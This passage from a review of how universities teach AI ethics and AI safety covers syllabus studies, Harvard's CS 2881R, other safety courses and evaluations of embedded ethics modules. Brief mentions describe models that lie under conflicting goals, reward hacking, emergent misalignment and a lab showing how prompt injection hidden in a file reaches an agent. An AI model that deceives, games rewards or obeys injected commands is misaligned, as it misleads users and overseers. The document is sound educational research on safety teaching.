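| Beyond the Horizon | Hypothetical future AI, such as the singularity or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 9 (3%) |

Only nine codes (3%) concerned future AI, but lessons on AI safety could also fall under other categories. A session on testing a model for dangerous failures would probably count as Practical Guidance, and one on a chatbot that deceives its users as Here and Now. A lesson's category can also depend on wording. Under Hooper's codebook, "fairness" points to Practical Guidance because it is a positive principle, while "algorithmic bias" points to Here and Now because it is a problem, although a teacher could use either term for the same lesson.

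Hooper mainly wanted to compare social and environmental issues. Of the 285 codes, 194 involved social implications and nine involved environmental ones, such as data centres' energy use. A few coding errors could not explain a gap that large. The count for future AI is less reliable, because reclassifying a handful of codes could double it. Hooper coded all the syllabi alone, and a second scholar reviewed the coding decisions and agreed with at least 70% of them. This was a fairly lenient check, because a reviewer who can see the original labels is more likely to agree with them than someone coding independently.

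The sample includes few undergraduate computer science courses. Of the 24 courses, 14 were outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Six of the ten STEM courses were for graduate students, which leaves four for undergraduates. Twenty-two of the 24 courses came from universities in the top US category for research activity. The search terms would also tend to miss technical courses with an ethics session and courses on AI safety, because their titles often don't include "ethics".

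### Why the figures do not show a trend

Garrett and colleagues found future AI in 26% of courses in 2020. Hooper's figure of 3% is a share of topic codes, not courses, so comparing the two doesn't show whether teachers have lost interest in the topic. If Hooper's nine codes came from nine different courses, then 38% of the 24 courses covered future AI, an increase. If they came from three courses, the share would be 13%, a decrease.

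Even if the studies used the same unit, they would not be comparable, because they define future AI differently. Garrett and colleagues included the future of work, while Hooper's category centres on ideas such as AGI. Some of what a teacher would have called "the future of AI" in 2020 is also ordinary technology now, so a course could change category while teaching the same lesson.

Bias appeared in 87% of Garrett and colleagues' courses but only 18% of the Indian courses studied by Mittal and colleagues. Teaching time is another reason the results differ. The US courses had a whole term for ethics, whereas most of the Indian courses had one session, which leaves room for only one or two topics. This could account for the whole gap, even if Indian teachers care just as much about bias.

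*Exploring AI Ethics Syllabi Through NLP Cluster Analysis* (Hooper and Lunn, 2024) came closer to measuring change by using the same software on 45 syllabi from before and after ChatGPT's release. That removes differences in method, but any change could still reflect which courses had a syllabus online in each period. The best test would apply the same codebook to the same courses every year.

### From the syllabus to the classroom

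A syllabus is good evidence of what a teacher planned. It can show whether ethics has its own session, how late in the course that session comes, and whether ethics counts toward the grade. The timing matters because teachers often leave ethics until the end of a course, where it is the first topic they cut if they fall behind.

A syllabus cannot show what was actually taught. Nadia's two sessions on unsafe deployment might appear only as "Deployment", and a researcher would have no reason to count them. Another course might list "AI safety" and spend ten minutes on it. Garrett and colleagues similarly note that if a syllabus doesn't mention ethics, it was not an explicit part of the course but may still have come up. Even a perfect record of the teaching would not reach the first of Kirkpatrick's levels, because it would not include how students responded.

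The research organisation Ithaka S+R surveyed 500 instructors at four-year US colleges in April 2026 for its report *AI Skills for College Graduates* (2026). The instructors rated the importance of 26 AI skills and reported which ones they taught. They gave the highest rating to using AI responsibly, which means following ethical, legal and company standards. They also gave high ratings to keeping a person accountable for decisions, disclosing the use of AI, checking its output and recognising the limits of one's own expertise.

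Two-thirds of the instructors surveyed said they taught students to disclose their use of AI, probably because of concerns about cheating. About half taught responsible use, checking output and human accountability. Far fewer taught students to automate tasks or redesign workflows, skills that employers in a separate survey valued much more than instructors did. Instructors did not always teach the skills they rated highly. One, at a college that was "still very anti-AI", called many of the skills "critically important (even though I don't teach about them)".

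The sample probably leans towards instructors who are interested in AI. Ithaka S+R invited 28,200 people and closed the survey after 500 had responded, and several people wrote back to refuse because they disapproved of AI. More importantly for computer science, only 27 of the 500 taught the subject, and HiBob, a human resources technology company, designed the list of skills for employees who use AI tools in non-technical jobs. An instructor could teach every skill under "AI safety, ethics, and governance" without explaining how to test a model before release.

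## Courses on AI safety and security

Some universities offer AI safety courses that teach students how to test an AI model for dangerous behaviour, though places may be limited. Harvard's CS 2881R is unusually easy to study from outside because its staff put the syllabus, lecture recordings, student projects and the university's course evaluation online.

### Harvard's CS 2881R

Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) describes a graduate-level course with 13 weekly meetings of two and three-quarter hours. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, first taught it in fall 2025. Students need to be comfortable with proofs, probability and information theory, know undergraduate-level machine learning, and be able to train a basic neural network.

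After an introduction, the 2025 course covered how companies train large language models. The third week dealt with prompt injection and with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Later topics included the written specifications that companies give their models, models that scheme or game their rewards, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), emotional reliance on chatbots, and military uses of AI. Barak planned an experiment for most of the lectures. The one for the week on scheming was meant to show how impossible tasks or conflicting goals can lead a model to lie.

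In fall 2026, Barak moved several topics earlier in the term. The table compares the two schedules, using students' notes on the first six lectures of 2026, which Barak (2026) posted.

| Topic | Fall 2025 | Fall 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks and security | Lecture 3, with Nicholas Carlini and Keri Warr of Anthropic | Lecture 2, with Carlini |
| How language models are trained | Lecture 2 | Lecture 3 |
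| AI that speeds up AI research | Lecture 6 | Lecture 4 |
| Economic effects | Lecture 9, with OpenAI's chief economist | Lecture 5, with the academic economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones |
| Reward hacking | Lecture 8, with researchers from Redwood Research and Apollo Research | Lecture 6, with John Schulman |

The security lecture also got a new title, "Cyber Capabilities". The 2025 version was mainly about attacks on AI models, so the new title suggests more attention to what models can do for an attacker.

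The course is selective. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), Barak told Harvard and MIT students that they had to submit an assignment called Homework Zero to apply. Roy Rinberg, the head teaching assistant, wrote in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* that applicants had to reproduce a published result on emergent misalignment, and that staff then chose students by their homework score, interest and background. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations too. About 70 students took the course. 274 people had filled in a form to express interest, though some of them may never have applied.

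About half of the 70 students were experienced undergraduates, so a survey that counted only courses with undergraduate course numbers would miss roughly 35 undergraduates. Undergraduates were still enrolling in fall 2026, when the students writing up lectures for Barak included a sophomore and a senior. But Rinberg doubted that the course would have gone as well if it had been an undergraduate course, because the staff put little emphasis on grades and relied on students wanting to learn.

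Some of the undergraduates were already involved in AI safety. Jay, who wrote a post with Natalia and Atticus in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction*, mentions helping to run Harvard's AI safety student group. Jay was taking the course to find threats that might have been missing from an existing picture of the field, and so started from a different place than a student who has never heard of reward hacking.

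In Harvard's *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), students reproduced a result from one of five papers for the midterm assignment and added a small variation, such as trying it on another model. For the final project, most worked in groups of two to four, wrote a paper of five to ten pages and presented a poster. One group studied subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output can pick up a hidden trait from data that seem unrelated to it, such as a liking for owls from lists of numbers. Two other groups looked for ways to identify an unnamed model from its answers to a small set of questions.

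Rinberg thought reproducing a headline figure from a paper made a good assignment because it is hard to do and easy to check. The twist kept students from simply running an AI coding tool on the paper's existing code, although Rinberg expected that better tools might eventually make even the twist too easy. Every group also had to write a one-page proposal and meet a teaching assistant, which made them think the project through in advance.

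The final projects started too late, in early November, with papers due in early December. Rinberg would also share the grading criteria sooner and give credit for the optional weekly presentations, which took students a lot of work. Rinberg thinks another university could copy the syllabus without famous guest lecturers, but it would need staff willing to put in a lot of time.

Harvard (2025) surveyed the 65 students on its list for the course and received 44 responses. Only 35 students rated the course overall, giving it an average of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. They rated the feedback on their work 3.59, slightly below the department's average. Students reported spending about five and a half hours a week on the course outside class, and 10 of 32 found it easy or very easy.

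The evaluation also included a question about whether the course had affected students' plans for future study or work. Of the 32 who answered, 18 chose "very much so" or "quite a bit", and only one chose "not at all". These answers are more relevant to later behaviour than a satisfaction rating, but they are a weak guide to it. A student who already wanted to work on AI safety and became more determined would count as affected, and one respondent described this. About half the class did not answer the question, and those who did have not yet had to choose between these plans and another job.

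One student complained that the course took industry work on safety "as gospel" and that posting almost every class on YouTube discouraged controversial discussion. The course page listed Barak's job at OpenAI as a potential conflict of interest. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak listed seven guests from other organisations, but acknowledged having more success recruiting speakers from OpenAI. Of the 29 students who answered a question about controversial topics, 27 said they felt comfortable expressing their views. This is only partial evidence against the complaint, since students who agree with a speaker have little reason to feel uncomfortable.

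### Courses at other universities

Tan and colleagues compared AI safety courses at four other US universities, using course pages from 2024 and 2025. They found that the courses commonly teach how models work, then how they fail, then how to evaluate them. The table combines their descriptions with Stanford's grading rules and *Teaching*, Princeton researcher Elad Hazan's list of courses.

| Course | Level | Topics | Student work |
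| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford CS120, Introduction to AI Safety | Undergraduate | Interpretability, robustness and attacks on models | Weekly quizzes, a final project and two peer reviews |
| Princeton COS 597Q, AI Safety & Alignment | Graduate and undergraduate | AI risks, alignment methods, interpretability and game theory | Readings, presentations and a final talk |
| Berkeley, Intro to AI Safety | Undergraduate, led by students | A general introduction | Readings, reflections and two or three small coding projects |
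| Carnegie Mellon 15-783, Trustworthy AI | Graduate | Unfamiliar data, privacy, poisoned training data and jailbreaks | Assignments and projects |

Stanford's final project is worth a third of the grade, and the quality of a student's peer reviews is worth a tenth. The weekly quizzes cover the lectures and required readings, so the teachers can see what each student has understood. Teachers can learn less about each student's understanding from Harvard's group projects, because one strong member can do most of a group's work.

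It is unclear how much coding the Princeton course involved. Tan and colleagues write that students did projects replicating or extending technical papers, but their summary table lists only readings and talks and rates the technical practice as "limited". Hazan's page lists the course as a previous offering, dated fall 2023. In spring 2025, Princeton had a graduate course with the same name but a different number, COS 598A. A researcher counting course numbers over several years might therefore find two AI safety courses, even though a student in any one year could find only one or none.

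A course's title is also a poor guide to its content. MIT's *C42 AI Alignment*, an undergraduate class open to everyone, covers the moral and political side of alignment as well as the computational side. Students study how designers can elicit the values of individuals and groups and build them into AI, and they compare decisions by AI with decisions by bureaucracies. Experience with algorithms or probability helps but isn't required.

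Penn's *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment* is a graduate course that uses theorems to study some of the same questions. It covers the difficulty of combining people's preferences. Companies often train a language model by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then fitting a score, r, that should be higher for the preferred answer. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No score can agree with all three majorities, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). Students who take this course will understand why "aligned with what people want" can be impossible to define, a problem that students who spent the term on jailbreaks may never have considered.

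AI tools make it harder to judge what students have learned from courses with take-home work. Carnegie Mellon's *Machine Learning in Production* usually has 100 to 170 students, and its goals include anticipating and mitigating risks. *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026) reports that AI agents can now do all of the course's old assignments. Kästner stopped using work done at home to test understanding and now relies on exams, conversations with teaching assistants and video demonstrations. At Harvard, Barak instead encouraged students to use AI as much as they could and expected more ambitious projects in return. This prepares students well for research, but their finished papers are weaker evidence of what they could explain or do without the tools.

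### Student reading groups

At some universities, students run their own introductions to AI safety, with no grade or credit at stake. MIT's student group offers an eight-week programme in which small sections meet weekly with an experienced teaching assistant. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) sets out the spring curriculum, which includes:

- trends in AI capabilities and forecasts of when AI will match human abilities
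- outer alignment, or the gap between what designers want and the goal they actually specify
- inner alignment, which covers deception and models that learn a different goal from the one in training
- threats such as AI-assisted bioterrorism, cyberwarfare and a gradual loss of human power
- ways to monitor and control models that may not be trustworthy
- interpretability, evaluations and government policy.

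The final topic is research and careers in AI safety, so the programme is partly a way of recruiting people to the field.

The group assigns no work outside the weekly meetings, which makes it easy for busy students to join but limits how much participants can practise. They can discuss reward hacking, for example, without having to find it in a model. The curriculum includes a self-paced introduction to neural networks, but this is background rather than practice in safety work. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the summer version from the same group, has the same format.

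Harvard's student group, AISST, runs a similar technical programme, with a weekly two-hour meeting and a free meal. According to the group's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, the programme has in the past received more than a hundred applications each semester and accepted about half. The group's *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* (2026) covers subjects such as legal liability and competition with China. Neither programme requires work beyond the meetings.

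If MIT's sections also last two hours, a participant spends about 16 hours on the programme. CS 2881R took more than 100 hours, with almost 36 in class and about 70 on outside work.

### A seven-week course in Japan

Tan and colleagues taught a graduate elective at a private science and engineering university in Japan. They found that most comparable courses there focused on ethics and general AI literacy. Their 2024 course had 35 students in seven project groups. It met for three and a half hours a week for seven weeks, which they treat as equivalent to a standard 14-week semester. Exchange students, including undergraduates, could join.

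The first two weeks covered machine learning and simple generative models. Students then studied alignment, interpretability, governance and the design of AI systems that accept correction. The course had no coding labs because the students had very different backgrounds and the teachers wanted them to concentrate on planning evaluations. At the midpoint, each team presented one concrete failure, such as a model stating false information with confidence, and proposed a test for it and one or two remedies. The final presentation and report on a larger evaluation plan made up half the grade, and attendance made up 20%.

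At the end, 19 of the 35 students (54%) answered an anonymous survey in which they rated how far they had achieved three learning outcomes, on a scale from 1 ("not at all achieved") to 5 ("sufficiently achieved").

| Outcome | Rated 4 or 5 | Rated 3 | Rated 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machine learning fundamentals | 16 of 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Breadth of AI applications | 16 of 19 | 1 | 2 |
| Ethics and safety reasoning | 16 of 19 | 1 | 2 |

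The three rows are identical, although the split between 4s and 5s varied a little. Students may have learned about equally well in all three areas. Or they may have formed a general opinion of the course and given similar answers to every question, in which case the survey is weak evidence about safety reasoning in particular.

Because 16 students did not reply, the survey result could be far off. If none of them would have given a 4 or 5, the true share for safety reasoning would be 16 of 35, or 46%. If all of them would have, it would be 32 of 35, or 91%. The true share is probably between these extremes, but there is not enough data in the survey to narrow the range.

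Even with a perfect response rate, the survey could not have shown how much students learned. Students took it only once, so one who could already reason about AI failures could honestly choose 5 without having gained anything from the course. Nobody checked the ratings against performance either. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give quizzes before and after the course or have an independent marker score anonymized reports, and they plan to add both kinds of check. The study also had no control group, and an end-of-course survey comes too early to measure retention or what students later do at work.

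The written comments are more useful for improving the course than for evaluating it. Several students wanted coding or live demonstrations, and some wanted fewer guest lectures and more discussion. In response, Tan and colleagues proposed demonstrations lasting five to eight minutes, such as a quick prompt injection attack, which the teacher could run without turning the class into a lab. One of the seven groups later published its project as a peer-reviewed workshop paper at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. The paper is evidence that the group could produce good work, though the group may have included students who would have written a paper anyway.

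### Security in programming courses and in AI courses

Ordinary programming and systems courses, which many more students take than courses on AI safety, can unintentionally teach insecure habits. In C, for example, the function strcpy copies text into a block of memory without checking that it fits. Text that is too long overwrites the neighbouring memory, and an attacker can sometimes use this to take control of the program. *How Secure Are Our Computer Systems Courses?* (Almansoori et al., 2020) found insecure functions of this kind in the code that systems courses used for teaching. A student can copy such an example, pass every test the teacher runs and never learn that it is dangerous. Finding out whether better teaching leads students to write safer code requires experiments.

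A programming course can also introduce AI security directly. In fall 2026, Brown's introductory course CSCI 0190 had a lab, *In the Loop* (2026), in which students build an agent, a program that lets a language model take actions on a computer. The model only takes in a list of messages and produces text. If that text contains a request to use a tool, such as one that opens a file, the student's program runs the tool, adds the result to the list, and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model has finished the task.

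The last part of the lab is about prompt injection. By then, students have written the code that puts a tool's result into the same list as the user's instructions, so they can more easily see how a command hidden in a file could reach the model. The lab's instructions also warn students that an agent could upload or delete everything on their computer, and that they are responsible for whatever happens. The lab costs little to run because the smaller of its two recommended models is about a two-gigabyte download and runs on a student's own machine.

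More advanced courses often need more computing power. Thinking Machines partly supported the homework and projects in UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) by giving students access to Tinker, its model-training service. At Harvard, Barak reimbursed groups about $50 for the midterm assignment and up to about $500 for the final project, although most spent much less. These sums are small for a wealthy university teaching 70 students, but they could be an obstacle for a large public university.

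The University of Massachusetts offered a graduate course in fall 2026 on attacks against AI systems and on what current defences can and cannot guarantee. UMass' *COMPSCI 684 Trustworthy & Responsible AI (formerly CS 690F)* (2026) assumes that students have already taken courses in security, machine learning and natural language processing. As its full title indicates, the course existed before 2026 under another number. Counting new catalogue entries would therefore overstate the growth of AI security teaching unless renumbered courses like this one were excluded.

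There are signs that universities will offer more courses on both safety and security. Harvard's 2026 schedule moved cyber capabilities earlier, and a grantmaker commenting on Rinberg's post invited other universities to run versions of the Harvard seminar and said they might help with administrative costs. However, a handful of course pages are not enough to estimate a growth rate, because new courses are easier to find online than those universities have quietly dropped.

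### How many students the courses reach

The number of courses can grow quickly while most students still learn nothing about AI safety. Suppose a department has 200 students in each year group and offers three safety and security electives with 20 places each. The electives reach 30% of a year group if 60 different students fill the places, but only 10% if the same 20 students take all three. Adding a fourth elective for those 20 students would leave the share unchanged.

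This kind of overlap is likely. Jay was helping to run a student group on AI safety when CS 2881R began, so adding the group's participants to the course's enrolment would count people like Jay twice. Prerequisites narrow the audience further. A student who has taken all the courses that UMass expects is already well on the way to specialising in AI or security.

A lab in a compulsory programming course would reach all 200 students in the department. It might last only two hours, so it could not replace a term of reproducing research papers. But ordinary technical courses rarely cover safety, and most of the students would spend more time on it in those two hours than they do now.

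## Surveys before and after an ethics module

Most evidence on whether a one- or two-session ethics module has any effect comes from surveys students fill in shortly before or after it.

### How Harvard builds a module

In Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme, a teacher and a philosopher choose each module's topic before the term starts, which gives the philosopher time to learn the technical material. Grosz and colleagues found that modules worked best when the topic raised a problem students already cared about, such as privacy.

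In a course on designing interactive systems, students considered whether software developers have a duty to make their products usable by people with disabilities. The philosopher led a discussion of what companies owe disabled users, and introduced the difference between what morality requires and what goes beyond duty, as well as John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. Students then played developers deciding whether to redesign their company's website, even if that meant working on it in their own time. For the assignment, they explained whether they would be obliged to make the product they were designing for the course inclusive if they developed it commercially.

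Grosz and colleagues recommend that the assignment count toward the course grade, even if only slightly. They also want the regular teacher to attend the session and bring up ethics at other points in the term, so that students don't see the module as optional. But Dougherty cites a review by Aadarsh Padiyath, which found that students who see no value in an ethics lesson tend to write whatever satisfies the marking scheme and avoid the underlying question.

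### What students thought of the pilot

Fourteen Harvard courses took part in the pilot between spring 2017 and spring 2018, three of them twice. After each session, students rated a few statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Grosz and colleagues published ten sets of results from nine of the courses. The table shows the lowest and highest shares of respondents who agreed, along with the figures for the introductory AI course.

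| Statement | Lowest | Highest | Introduction to AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The session was interesting | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| It was relevant to me | 78% | 100% | 80% |
| It helped me think more clearly about the moral issues | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| It increased my interest in learning about them | 72% | 100% | 80% |
| I would like more ethics in future computer science courses | 73% | 100% | 100% |

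These results measure reaction, the first of Kirkpatrick's levels. This includes the statement about clearer thinking, because students were judging their own thinking, and Grosz and colleagues did not report whether the students' reasoning had improved. In the AI course, everyone who replied wanted more ethics teaching, although only 60% thought the session had made their thinking clearer. That gap could reflect the answers of just two students. All five figures for the course are multiples of 20%, as they would be if only five students had replied, and the published table doesn't give the number of respondents.

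The pilot also had no survey before the session, so some students may have been just as interested in ethics beforehand. Grosz and colleagues' "hypothesis" was that repeated modules make ethical thinking a habit. They wanted to test it by following students through their degrees and into their careers, and didn't claim to have shown a lasting effect.

### Toronto's comparison group

Researchers at the University of Toronto surveyed students before and after the teaching, and compared them with students who had no module. In winter 2021, Diane Horton, Sheila McIlraith and colleagues put two modules into a second-semester programming course for computer science majors. They published the results in 2022 as *Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses: Does it Work?*

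The topic was contact tracing (finding people who have been near an infected person) during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to the University of Toronto, students saw how a data structure from the course could form the basis of a tracing system, and the ethical problems of collecting the data. They had to argue for the interests of an assigned person or group, such as health professionals or people for whom privacy mattered most. The roles were meant to make the discussion feel safe by not requiring anyone to reveal a personal opinion. A short writing exercise counted for 1% of the course grade.

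Horton and colleagues measured the effect with their own questionnaire, Ethics Attitudes and Self-Efficacy (EASE). Its six questions cover students' interest in the ethics of technology and their confidence in dealing with ethical issues. Each question is worth up to seven points, for a maximum score of 42. The average scores below come from *Notes on : ‘Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses’*, an online summary of the paper.

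| Group | Students | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two modules | 217 | 28.14 | 32.39 | +4.25 |
| No module | 624 | 27.87 | 28.21 | +0.34 |

At the end of the study, students who had taken the modules scored 4.18 points higher than the others, or about 0.7 of a point per question. The standard deviations were 5.87 and 7.15, or about 6.8 combined, so the effect size d is roughly 0.6. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average student with modules scored higher than about 73% of the comparison group. That is a sizeable difference for two modules, and with this many students it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

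The modules may not have caused all of the increase in scores. The comparison students took a different programming course, and students were not randomly assigned to the two courses. Women made up 38% of the comparison group but only 24% of the group with modules, and the comparison group also had a larger share of first-generation college students. The two groups had nearly the same EASE scores at the start, which rules out the simplest selection effect, that the students with modules already cared more about ethics. But something else about their course, such as an unusually engaging teacher, could have raised their scores. A randomised trial would have resolved most of these doubts.

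The score combines interest with confidence, so even if the modules caused the whole rise, a student could gain four points by becoming more interested in ethics but no more confident about handling a problem. The six answers tended to rise and fall together, which is a reason to add them up, but it doesn't show that students with high scores would handle an ethical problem any better. Horton and colleagues relied entirely on students' self-reports. A natural next step would be to give students specific scenarios and see whether they can identify the ethical issues.

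The timing probably helped the modules too. The second one was in week 12, so students probably filled in the final survey soon afterwards. The pandemic had also put contact tracing in the news. A module on, say, the privacy of shopping records might have had less effect.

### Extra modules and the gap between terms

In a 2023 follow-up called *Is More Better When Embedding Ethics in CS Courses?*, Horton and colleagues studied students who had modules in more than one course. Abdalla and colleagues summarise three of the findings. A first module was again beneficial, replicating the 2022 result. Having several modules in the same term did not raise students' self-reported efficacy further. EASE scores fell between terms, but a module in a later term restored them to their earlier level.

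The extra modules may have taught students something even though scores didn't rise further within a term. A student who takes a module on contact tracing in one course and a module on biased data in another learns about two problems, but EASE has no questions about either, so the score could stay the same. Students are unlikely to have stopped gaining because they were near the top of the scale, since the average after two modules in the 2022 study was about 32 out of 42.

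The fall between terms is more worrying, because it suggests that at least part of the effect fades within months. Students may forget what they discussed and lose confidence as a result. Or they may give more socially desirable answers straight after a module. Scores would then fall once the session was no longer fresh in their minds and rise again after the next module, even if students had neither learned nor forgotten anything.

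EASE scores alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, but researchers could do so by giving students a short marked exercise with each survey. If EASE scores fell over the break but exercise marks did not, students would have kept the skill and lost only some of their enthusiasm or confidence. If both fell, the next module would have to reteach some of the material.

Horton and colleagues concluded that "a modest number of periodic exposures" over a degree may be enough to sustain students' attitudes and confidence, according to the abstract in the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*. The university planned that by 2025 a typical computer science student would have at least one module in each of the four years. This is a sensible way to spread out a small amount of teaching, but the finding is about keeping EASE scores up. A department that wanted graduates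 who could test a model for unequal error rates might need to teach several sessions close together, since each step builds on the one before.

### Toronto students on work placements

The next Toronto study, *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?* (Horton, Liu and colleagues, 2024), came closer to measuring transfer. It examined whether the modules led students to learn more about ethics on their own. It also examined whether students who had gone on to a work placement in industry or research were better at recognising ethical issues there, and whether they thought the modules had helped them deal with those issues.

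The answers were encouraging, though Horton and colleagues wrote that the modules "can" have this kind of effect and that the question needed further assessment. Horton was more confident in a University of Toronto article, saying the team had evidence that students were "better able to identify ethical issues arising in their work".

The evidence comes from students' own accounts, which are a poor measure of how well students notice ethical problems, since they cannot report the ones they missed. A student who reports three problems may be more observant than one who reports none, or may have had a placement with more problems. To tell the difference, researchers would need someone else to review the same projects and count what the students missed. The accounts are better evidence of whether students found the modules useful, since a student can describe using an idea from class in a particular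 conversation at work. Even then, a student asked about an ethics module may credit it with something that common sense or a good manager would have achieved anyway.

### Similar surveys elsewhere

Northeastern University also embeds modules in its computer science courses. The modules teach values analysis, in which students examine the values at stake in a technology's design. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* reports positive results from the programme. Embedded modules had become popular faster than evidence of their benefits had appeared, and the researchers wanted to help close that gap.

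At Virginia Tech, Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025) took an interdisciplinary approach to teaching ethics in three courses, one of them for graduate students. Like the Toronto researchers, they examined students' self-efficacy on ethics topics, but they also looked at whether students thought ethics belonged in the curriculum. A student could feel confident about discussing ethics and still think it has no place in a programming course.

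*Enhancing University Curricula with Integrated AI Ethics Education* (Deb, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes AI ethics modules lasting one to three weeks in seven courses "from Art to Chemistry". Computer scientists and teachers from the other subjects together planned case studies and activities in which students used chatbots and image generators. Afterwards, students were significantly more confident about discussing AI ethics, applying its principles and reasoning about it.

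Those modules were longer than the ones at Harvard and Toronto, and students worked with the systems they were discussing. But the programme was for other disciplines, so it offers limited evidence about computer science students. An art student may start with little idea of how an image generator works and so have more confidence to gain. "Significantly" here means only that chance is an unlikely explanation, so the rise could still be small.

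### How rarely researchers observe students using ethics

Studies across the field commonly rely on surveys. Noelle Brown and colleagues (2024) conducted a systematic review, using stated rules to find and select 100 papers on computing ethics education published through 2022 in Association for Computing Machinery venues. Dougherty reports that the papers were concentrated in machine learning, data science, human-computer interaction, software engineering and introductory programming. AI teaching was therefore well represented.

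Abdalla and colleagues, citing the review, point out that only a few studies have observed or evaluated students applying what they learned about ethics in realistic situations. Most use substitutes, such as satisfaction, interest, awareness of ethical dilemmas, or comments and written work from the course. A teacher can collect these easily, without an outside marker or a way of contacting graduates. They also tend to produce positive results, which may have helped modules to spread.

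Students' self-reports can be misleading. In *Integration of Engineering Ethics*, students in engineering courses that had added ethics lectures reported that they were more aware of ethical issues and better able to deal with them. Their teachers also gave them quizzes and a final exam. Students seemed to remember the material well right after the lectures but did poorly when they had to apply it, a problem the survey alone would not have revealed.

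These exams were in engineering rather than computer science, and one set cannot establish how often students' confidence fails to match their ability. But they do show that checking takes little extra work. A course that already has an exam could add a question about an unfamiliar system, and a marker who doesn't know which students took the module could grade the answers.

### The case for modules over whole courses

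Supporters of embedding often begin with the failings of standalone courses. According to Abdalla and colleagues, a growing number of scholars argue that teaching ethics separately reinforces the idea that it isn't really part of computer science. Dougherty's November 2026 paper on theory courses goes further, describing a "growing recognition" that standalone courses did not reliably transfer to students' technical work. It cites only Grosz and colleagues for this.

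Their evidence was their own experience of teaching two electives, one on privacy and technology and the other on the design of intelligent systems. They saw students lose sight of ethics when absorbed in a technical task. But both electives, unlike isolated ethics courses, combined ethics with technical material all term. In a unit on self-driving cars, for example, students experimented with reinforcement learning and also studied how a car should behave when it cannot avoid a collision.

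The observation is therefore little evidence about whether separate ethics courses fail. If anything, it counts against embedding, because students forgot about ethics even in courses that integrated it much more thoroughly than a one-session module can. Grosz and colleagues could reply that they never expected one module to be enough, and that the benefit should come from meeting ethics in many different courses. That is reasonable, but the pilot did not test whether this repeated exposure helps.

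Some better evidence suggests that students struggle to use what they learn in a full course. Abdalla and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi of students in a computing ethics course at a small university in the US Midwest. When the students considered hypothetical decisions, such as whether to meet a deadline by delivering software that might have bugs, few referred to the ethical theories they had studied. But a student can make a good decision without naming a theory, and the result doesn't show that modules would have worked better.

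Drake, Griffin and colleagues (2005), in *Engineering Ethical Curricula*, compared students at Georgia Tech who took a full-term ethics course, students who took an engineering course with an ethics module, and a control class with no ethics teaching. All three groups took the Defining Issues Test before and after. In this test, which Rest helped to develop, people read moral dilemmas and judge which considerations matter most in resolving them.

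Students in the full course improved more than those who had the module, but neither group improved significantly more than the control class. This doesn't prove that the two formats had no effect, because a modest gain can fail to reach significance, and a test of general moral reasoning may not measure what students learn about the problems of their own profession. Drake and colleagues recommended teaching ethics at several points in the degree, with examples from the students' discipline. Harvard later built a similar program, but the Georgia Tech study had tested only a single module.

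The strongest support for tying ethics to a technical course may come from outside computing. *Can Online Academic Integrity Instruction Affect University Students’ Perceptions of and Engagement in Academic Dishonesty?* evaluated a short online course on academic integrity at the University of Auckland. The course had little or no effect on students' views or behaviour. Earlier research had found that similar instruction greatly reduced plagiarism when it was part of a particular course. The Auckland researchers concluded that their version had probably failed to transfer because it was not connected to anything else the students were studying, but they did not test this explanation by running a connected version for comparison. Plagiarism is also a simpler problem than AI risk, since students already know they are writing an essay when they are tempted to plagiarise.

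Standalone courses have advantages that the surveys do not measure. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) criticises embedded teaching for lacking an ethical framework that students can use across different settings. A student might learn about privacy in a databases course and about bias in a machine learning course, and still have no method for a case that involves both. Nadia's hospital program is such a case, because checking whether it is fair to older patients would mean collecting more of their medical records. A full course has time to compare ways of settling that conflict, which fourteen unconnected modules may never cover.

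Embedding ethics modules also takes more coordination than their small share of class time suggests. Grosz and colleagues found that one philosopher could handle three or four courses a term, so a department with modules in 20 courses at once would need five to seven philosophers. They considered it impractical to recruit that many doctoral students from a single philosophy department, and Harvard began to hire postdoctoral fellows as well. A computer science teacher can easily invite a colleague to give a single guest lecture, but Judith Uchidiuno, an assistant professor quoted by Georgia Tech, thought that a lasting arrangement would depend on computer science departments recognising the importance of ethics.

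Large surveys have not settled whether full courses or brief modules work better. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025) reports that students who had completed some ethics teaching scored higher on measures such as belief in their own effectiveness, but it does not separate the two formats. Students who took more ethics may also have started with more of that belief.

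Dougherty says the "deepest claim" of the embedding movement is that it produces graduates who reason ethically about the systems they build, but knows of no test of this for theory courses. Dougherty proposes testing whether students who discuss ethics in a theory course use ethical reasoning in their later technical courses. Without waiting for anyone to graduate, researchers could hide an ethical problem in a software project the following year and compare students whose section of the theory course had included the discussions with those whose section hadn't.

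## Studies that compare or follow students over years

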